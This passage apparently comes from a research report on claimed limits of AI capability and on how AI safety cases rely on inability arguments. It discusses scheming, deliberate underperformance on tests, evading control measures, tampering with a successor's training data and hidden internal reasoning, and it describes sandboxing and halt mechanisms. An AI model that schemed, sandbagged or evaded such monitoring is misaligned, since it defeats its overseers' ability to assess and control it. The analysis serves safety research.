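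Reasoning models did not have this weakness. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn, whereas R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under the formula, small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. A model with a constant error rate of 1% per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 0.1% it has an even chance of completing 693.

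### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided the problem without using a better model. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They requested each move separately from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each request contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The system repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other.

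If the model is right with probability *p* and has only one wrong alternative, the vote selects the right move with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a required lead of three votes, a wrong move wins the vote about one time in a billion. The system would therefore have a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and the real system made no errors. Without voting, the chance of success would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

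Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, and it fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced repeated mistakes, but one move still took 18 rounds. Their task also divides neatly into small steps and has a known strategy. Planning an attack may not divide so neatly. Still, a developer could not use a model's error rate per step to rule out a long harmful task, because a user can add voting after release.

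Two theorems from 2026 revive LeCun's conclusion with different mathematics. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* derives an exponential loss of good judgement over long chains of reasoning, but it assumes the underlying decay instead of proving it. By its own analysis, dividing the task into segments and resetting between them prevents the loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. These results might describe one unbroken attempt at a task, but Meyerson and colleagues have already shown that a system does not have to work that way.

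### Whether agents have a half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an AI agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task's length grew by a fixed amount, the agent's half-life. Its 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, would be about a third of its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) had found a larger gap, a factor of four to six. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

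Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would have a 50% success rate on tasks of 2.6 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of 38 minutes. The first length is about four times the second, whereas it would be about three times if every task had the same half-life. The ratio is higher because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easier kind, even though the risk of failure never changes within any task.

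Running each task several times can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao did this with METR's older data, the results for the five leading models pointed to a risk that *rises* during a task. That interpretation depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and the results from the newer data were inconclusive.

The half-life grows with each generation of models, so it was never a fixed ceiling. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found in November 2026 that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

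### A proof that human-level AI cannot be learned

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published what they presented as a formal proof that training on data cannot feasibly produce human-level AI. They imagined an engineer with perfect access to examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer must find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately at least slightly more often than chance.

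The proof works by contradiction. It starts from a puzzle that theorists consider intractable, meaning that no method solves large instances in a reasonable time. The solver receives a stream of data and must decide whether some short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. If the engineer had a learning method that always worked, the solver could run it on the stream and check whether the resulting program beat chance. This would solve the puzzle, so if the puzzle is intractable, no such method exists.

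In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof rules out a method that can learn from every data source a computer can sample quickly, including a cryptographic function designed to look random. An engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, a record of chess games contains only moves that the rules allow.

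The same proof would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks have done this well for years. It would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and whether human-level AI is learnable remains an open mathematical question. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular kind of data is hard to learn. A developer who wanted to prove that a model cannot learn to design pathogens would face the same difficulty with biological data.

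### The mistakes of GPT-2

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay about GPT-2. He had given the model simple prompts about everyday situations, such as how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one, and its continuations were often absurd. He concluded that training a model to predict text does not produce understanding, and that researchers should invest in other approaches.

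Larger models trained in much the same way soon answered many of these prompts correctly. Marcus then found new mistakes in GPT-3, and later models avoided many of those too. His observations were accurate, but they implied a limit on the whole method only if more data and compute would not help.

The dispute led to several bets. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader that within three years image generators would correctly draw complicated scenes that the generators of the time muddled. He declared victory in 2025. In 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten much harder tasks, including writing long programs without bugs and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

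Marcus has already turned out to be wrong about mathematics. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Marcus dismissed an optimistic forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Marcus's broader complaint that models lack sound judgement has held up better. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

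### Running out of text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and his colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up the world's high-quality text before 2026. People write new text slowly, while training datasets were growing very fast. If the stock is *S* tokens, the largest dataset has *D* and datasets grow by a factor of *g* each year, the stock runs out after

log(S/D) / log g

years. In 2024 Epoch AI revised its estimate of the stock to about 300 trillion tokens of public text, which developers would fully use at some point between 2026 and 2032. Meta had just trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If the largest dataset doubled in size every year from then on, it would reach 300 trillion in 4.3 years, or around 2028.

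The original date was too early mainly because of which text Villalobos and his colleagues assumed was good enough for training. They counted sources such as books, news and scientific papers, but developers found that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well. Researchers also found that a model can be trained on the same text about four times with little loss of benefit. In the example, this repetition would postpone the shortage by two years.

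The later forecast could still prove correct about the supply of human-written text. Even then, it would not put a ceiling on capability, because developers can also use reinforcement learning and text written by models. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026, just when the original forecast implied a shortage of text.

### How forecasters have done

Todd compared AI forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

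Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 prominent predictions. Of the five settled by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true.

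| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
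| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 (forecasting survey) | 88% | 81% |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete (Geoffrey Hinton) | By 2021 | Has not happened |

Some errors in the first four rows are very large. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about FrontierMath, but his forecast was still 62 points too low, over seven times the typical error of the best method that Pimpale and his colleagues tested. He explains that he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would continue. He also says he failed to appreciate that when a score is very low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress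 as one from 10% to 20%.

The overestimates matter less for a safety case, because they lead only to unnecessary precautions. Anyone relying on the next forecast also has to allow for changes in the pace of progress. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if that estimate is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast nine months earlier.

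### Which limits held

The table covers claimed limits from the Manhattan Project to 2026. "Held but bypassed" means that the claim is true of the system it describes, but people found a way around the limit.

| Claimed limit | Outcome | What was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A fission bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere | Held | The physicists chose assumptions that favoured ignition |
| Compressed language models have a limited error on new text | Held | The bound limits error and not ability |
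| A transformer with a fixed number of layers fails at following long chains of references | Held | It applies only to inputs far longer than any in use |
| A perceptron needs a detector connected to every point to compute parity | Held but bypassed | New method: more layers, with units connected to every input |
| A transformer can solve only TC⁰ problems in a single pass | Held but bypassed | New method: chain of thought |
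| A network cannot store more bits than its weights contain | Held but bypassed | New method: search tools |
| A yes-or-no reward teaches at most one bit per attempt | Held but bypassed | Rewards can bring out abilities from pretraining |
| Reinforcement learning cannot teach a task on which the model never succeeds | Held but bypassed | New method: fine-tuning on examples first |
| A network design limits the depth of unwritten reasoning | Held but bypassed | New method: designs that repeat layers or reuse internal states |
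| A model lacks knowledge that a filter removed from its data | Held in some tests but bypassed | Fine-tuning, or relevant text in the prompt |
| Pythia models solve at most about 14% of GSM8K problems in one attempt | Held but bypassed | New method: different training data, or repeated attempts |
| Networks with several layers can do little more than perceptrons | Wrong | False premise, exposed by a new training method |
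| Networks with more weights than data will fail on new examples | Wrong | False premise: a missing guarantee implies failure |
| No transformer can compute parity | Wrong | False premise: a proof for hard attention covers soft attention |
| Agents cannot do tasks that need more than N² · d operations | Wrong | False premise: an undercount of the operations |
| Long answers are almost certain to contain a fatal error | Wrong | False premises about errors, then new methods |
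| Models like GPT-3 cannot compare the meanings of a word in context | Wrong | Scaling: about five times as much compute |
| GPT-2's mistakes reveal a limit of text prediction | Mostly wrong | Mainly scaling |
| High-quality text will run out before 2026 | Wrong | False premise about which text is useful |
| OpenAI's loss will keep falling by only 0.022 a year | Wrong | Faster progress in pretraining |
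| Nobody can feasibly train human-level AI on data | Undecided | The published proof has a false premise |
| Developers will use up public text between 2026 and 2032 | Undecided | Depends on how fast datasets grow |
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP are harmless | Undecided | Depends on algorithmic progress |
| A model no stronger than a tested one is safe | Undecided | Depends on how thorough the tests were |
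| Language models inevitably become unreliable over long outputs | Undecided | The theorems assume decay or exclude recovery |

Scaling was the main cause in only two of these cases. More often, either somebody changed the system or the argument contained a false premise. A developer can look for false premises before training, but cannot list the methods other people will invent.

The proportion of failures in the table is not an estimate of how likely the next bound is to fail, because people remember and rebut sweeping predictions that turned out wrong, but nobody writes an article when a network stores no more than its weights can hold. Scorecards can have the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately follows the loudest predictions. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the sceptic Luu had seen cited most widely, who had called Meta a dying company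 before its revenue rose by 22% in a year. A fair failure rate would require a list of bounds recorded before the outcomes were known, including the unremarkable ones. Forecasting panels now keep such lists for test scores, but nobody seems to keep one for claims that a model will be unable to do something.

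## How safety cases use arguments from inability

AI companies regularly claim in safety cases that a model is unable to do something dangerous, though no one tracks these claims. They usually support them with tests of the finished model. A bounding calculation could replace some of that evidence, but only for the part of the argument about what the model can do. The rest of the argument is about how the harm could happen.

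### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Safety cases come from older industries where accidents can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing an AI system, including training it, and about releasing it.

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this model will not help a novice make a pathogen during the six months we offer it to the public". The developer breaks this into narrower claims until evidence can support each of them directly. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the narrow claims, and from those to the broad one. A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the case. It may contradict the claim itself, as when a user has already got a recipe for a pathogen from the model, or break the link between the evidence and the claim,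 as when the testers asked about the wrong pathogen.

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, sets out the procedure for AI. The developer describes the whole system, including other software and the people who monitor it, and lists the outcomes it must avoid. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody will steal the weights. Next it examines each part of the system separately, and finally how the parts could cause harm together. The case succeeds if the estimated probability of a catastrophe during the deployment period is below a limit (0.1% in the paper's example).

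They distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer can use:

- *Inability:* the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.
- *Control:* the system might be able to cause one, but restrictions and monitoring prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness:* the system could cause one despite the restrictions, but it reliably behaves as intended.
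- *Deference:* AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

### The six premises of an inability argument

According to Clymer and colleagues, the standard inability argument has six premises. A red team is a group that plays the attacker.

1. A red team has identified ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper substitutes for the real thing. A system that fails at them could not carry out the harmful strategies either.
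3. The system fails at the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for example on human demonstrations.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will still be unable to do the tasks after any learning or modification during the deployment period.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI system are.

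Premises 3, 4 and 5 together set an upper bound on capability, and the other three set the minimum requirement. A bound computed before training could therefore replace or support only premises 3, 4 and 5. If a developer proved that a planned model could not store the database a fraud required, it would not have to test whether the finished model had memorised the database, or whether fine-tuning had brought out everything the model had stored. But someone would still have to show that the fraud requires the database and that no search tool could supply it.

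Different bounds support different premises. A limit on serial depth satisfies premise 5, because fine-tuning cannot raise the limit. A filter on the training data supports premise 3, but premise 5 fails if outsiders can fine-tune the model. A relative bound contributes least, because it relies on tests of an older model, so any mistake in premise 4 also affects the bound.

One advantage of a calculation over a test is that the model can't influence it. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, but it can't change the size of its training run or the contents of its dataset. A bound that is too uncertain to stand alone can therefore still be valuable as an independent argument alongside a test.

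Clymer and his colleagues expect premise 6 to be hard to justify, because no red team will think of every strategy or find the best supporting software. They suggest a developer could argue that such software will improve too little to matter, or could monitor how it improves and reassess the model. A computed bound would help only if it covered the model together with its tools, and few known bounds do.

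### Inability and scheming

Inability arguments are especially attractive for harms that a model might cause on its own initiative, because nobody has a reliable test of a model's aims. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, examine the case of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

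P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

A *scheming inability* argument is meant to show that the first factor is small because the system doesn't understand its situation or reason well enough to scheme. A *harm inability* argument is meant to show that the third factor is small because the system could not do serious damage even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. Control measures can also reduce the third factor. Balesni and colleagues think research on the second factor is too immature for a safety case to depend on.

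Suppose that the acceptable risk is 0.1% and that the developer does not rely on the model's good behaviour, so the second factor is 1. If control measures stop nine out of ten attempts, the third factor is 0.1, and the probability that the model can scheme must be at most 1%. Without the control measures, if every attempt caused harm, that probability would have to be at most 0.1%. A bound that leaves a 1% chance of error would therefore be sufficient only with the control measures.

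The third factor in this calculation applies to a model that can scheme after all, and so is more capable than the developer believed. Such a model would probably also be better at evading the control measures. If it evaded them half the time instead of one time in ten, the risk would be 0.5%, five times the limit. The developer therefore has to test its control measures against a stronger opponent than it expects the model to be. Balesni and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently estimate such probabilities accurately, and they offer the formula mainly as a way to organise the argument.

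Most of their evidence would come from tests, but some could come from understanding how a system works or how a developer made it. They believe the most worrying schemers could do a lot of hidden reasoning in their internal activity. If a system can reason only in text that people can read, scheming is much easier to detect. A limit on serial depth, calculated from the network design, could help show that a system can reason only in this way, but nobody knows how many consecutive steps scheming needs.

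Researchers might also identify features of training that have produced scheming models before, and a developer could then show that its own process lacks them. This evidence would be available before the training run, but it would be about what the model will try to do rather than what it can do.

The timing matters because scheming could do harm before a model is released. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that tampers with its successor's training data while its developer is using it for research. An argument made before training would come early enough to prevent this, whereas tests of the finished model could come too late.

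### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published the fullest inability argument for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned severe harm from a model that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
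- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

It follows that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind needed to show only that the model lacked one of the two abilities. The argument is valid as long as both branches refer to the same level of each ability. DeepMind supported the minimum requirement in the first branch with other researchers' work and its own analysis of threats. It supported the upper bound in the second with tests on proxy tasks. A bound computed before training could have replaced evidence only in the second branch.

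Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months looking for defeaters and published the results in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests, but found serious problems, many of them in the first branch.

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers responded with two accidents that caused large losses without any stealth, because people had access to an important system and the usual checks failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses of an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the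 trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both cases were also accidents, and causing a disaster on purpose requires picking a harmful change that will get past review, which may take some skill at concealment. But DeepMind needed to show that it takes the skill of the best humans, and the reviewers found only what they considered an intuitive analogy, with no worked examples or data. They also concluded that the sources DeepMind cited on situational awareness showed that it matters for safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm.

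Other defeaters concerned the scope of the case. DeepMind had not specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It had described the setting as internal deployment, which could mean a small research group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and control over products such as Android and Search. The reviewers also pointed out that a model incapable of severe harm itself could weaken the company's safeguards, and a more capable successor could then exploit the weakness. An inability argument that considers one model at a time would not cover this risk.

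Another concern was how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind's policy assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. But the case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and the company is working to increase some of them because they make its products more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observations would invalidate it.

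They concluded that these concerns "materially affect the scope of the safety case" and its usefulness for decisions. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in its deployment decision or had written it only as research. Even a perfect bounding calculation of Gemini's stealth would not have fixed the weak part of the case, which was its claim about how much stealth a disaster requires.

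### Decisions before and during training

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases for training runs an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must explain how the developer discourages bad behaviour during training, isolates the model from other systems and monitors the model's behaviour.

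A second employee then looks for defeaters and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders from research and safety, including the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

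OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the precautions from research to staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training takes place offline. The system automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, and a halt order stops a research job's output within 35 seconds.

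Neither set of rules relies on a computed upper bound. Isolation and monitoring are control measures, and efforts to discourage bad behaviour support an argument from trustworthiness. A bound could still help, because a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that contains a model with mediocre hacking skills may not contain a more skilled one. If OpenAI could calculate the limit of a planned model's abilities, it would know how strong to make the sandbox. Without that figure, it relies on repeatedly trying to break its own defences.

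OpenAI's proposed common limits on perplexity come closer to a bounding calculation, because a developer can predict perplexity before a training run. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company would also use other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards are adequate before continuing. These limits are still policy thresholds, so they do not rule out any particular ability.

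Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation and sets out five principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Lifland (2026) quotes and responds to them for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. A model significantly more capable than earlier ones could not be used to help improve its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

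A bounding calculation would fit most naturally in the assessment at the start of training, because there is no finished model to test. But Amodei does not propose one, and a company could meet the requirement with a forecast and a description of its safeguards. The waiting period avoids the need for prediction because it begins once a model exists, and people can use the time to study what the model can do. Lifland welcomes the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland also supports a government power to block training, but expects disputes over when to use it because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

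### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an argument about a leading model can still depend on inability. The first of the eight main claims in its misalignment section is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern the models' aims and the safeguards around them. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The second limitation means that even a correct finding about these models would be weak evidence about a larger one.

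Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

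This fairly brief review covered Anthropic's internal report, without wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. The conclusion is reassuring about the July models, but it rests mainly on their limits, so Anthropic can't rely on it much once its models outgrow them. If it had rested mainly on safeguards, the company might have been able to strengthen those as its models improved.

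METR had much more non-public data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But they suggest that the safety margin was shrinking, and that neither the company nor its reviewers could say exactly where the models stood, even with finished models to examine.

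### Objections to relying on safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in January 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. Such a case would have to give others checkable evidence that the risk of an existential catastrophe was very low. Greenblatt doubted that companies would solve the technical problems in time, or that a company unable to make its case would stop while its competitors continued.

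*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a similar argument against proposals to let auditors halt development when a safety case fails to convince them. Its main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements. Under strong pressure to let development continue, they would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies could then advertise the approval.

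An inability argument is that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, so it avoids the central objection. A reliable upper bound on the model's capabilities would therefore be the best possible answer to Westover. But the companies whose decisions matter most are building models for which this argument is becoming hard to defend.

Westover also objects that developers who rely on a safety case may stop too late, like a driver who plans to brake at the edge of a cliff. Westover imagines a magic box that correctly reports whether a deployment would cause direct harm. Relying on the box alone would still be a mistake, because a spy could steal the methods behind a harmless model and use them to build a dangerous one. A bounding calculation has the same limitation, since it can cover what one planned run will produce but not what somebody else will do with a better training method discovered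 in the process.

Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of verifying safety cases is premature for another reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She also thinks it is hard to bound this risk confidently even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves much faster. She wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

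Parts of these objections have reasonable replies. A written argument lets other people find its mistakes. Six part-time reviewers found a weak premise in DeepMind's case because the company had stated it openly. To counter the pressure on auditors, Clymer and colleagues recommend that a regulator also hear a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that auditors be able to withdraw approval when new evidence appears. OpenAI's dissent reports serve a similar purpose inside the company. Westover accepts that risk assessment should inform how fast AI develops, but objects to making it the only means of slowing development.

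None of these replies supplies the missing method for showing that a highly capable model is safe. Westover prefers rules that do not need such a method, such as limits on the compute companies may use for AI research or a six-month delay before new models can be used in that research. A regulator can enforce these rules without knowing what any model can do. They also restrict models that would have been harmless, which a trustworthy bound would avoid.

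### Which models can still rely on inability

Clymer and his colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would rely first on arguments from inability and then increasingly on arguments from control and trustworthiness. The leading companies are now well into that change. OpenAI's rules for training consist mostly of control measures, and Anthropic's report combines a claim about limited capability with many claims about aims and safeguards. As a model acquires an ability, a correct upper bound must rise too, so a better calculation would eventually only confirm that the inability argument had failed. Developers could still use it to learn in advance when they will need stronger safeguards.

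Inability remains a realistic argument for small general models that are clearly weaker than ones already tested. It can be even stronger for a specialised model with a narrow range of outputs. For example, a network that sorts X-ray images into ten categories conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per answer, so it would need about 24,000 answers to pass on a 10-kilobyte manual, even if it had been trained to do so. The developer can calculate this limit from the design before training, and it holds for every setting of the weights.

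The speciality has to be harmless. A small model trained on viral proteins may be more dangerous than a much larger model trained on ordinary text, and its narrow outputs may be exactly what an attacker wants. Publishing the weights makes premise 5 harder to satisfy, because the deployment period then has no end and anyone can alter the network. This hardly matters for the X-ray network, because an attacker who attached a new output layer that writes text would still have to teach the network language and biology, and would do better to start with another model.
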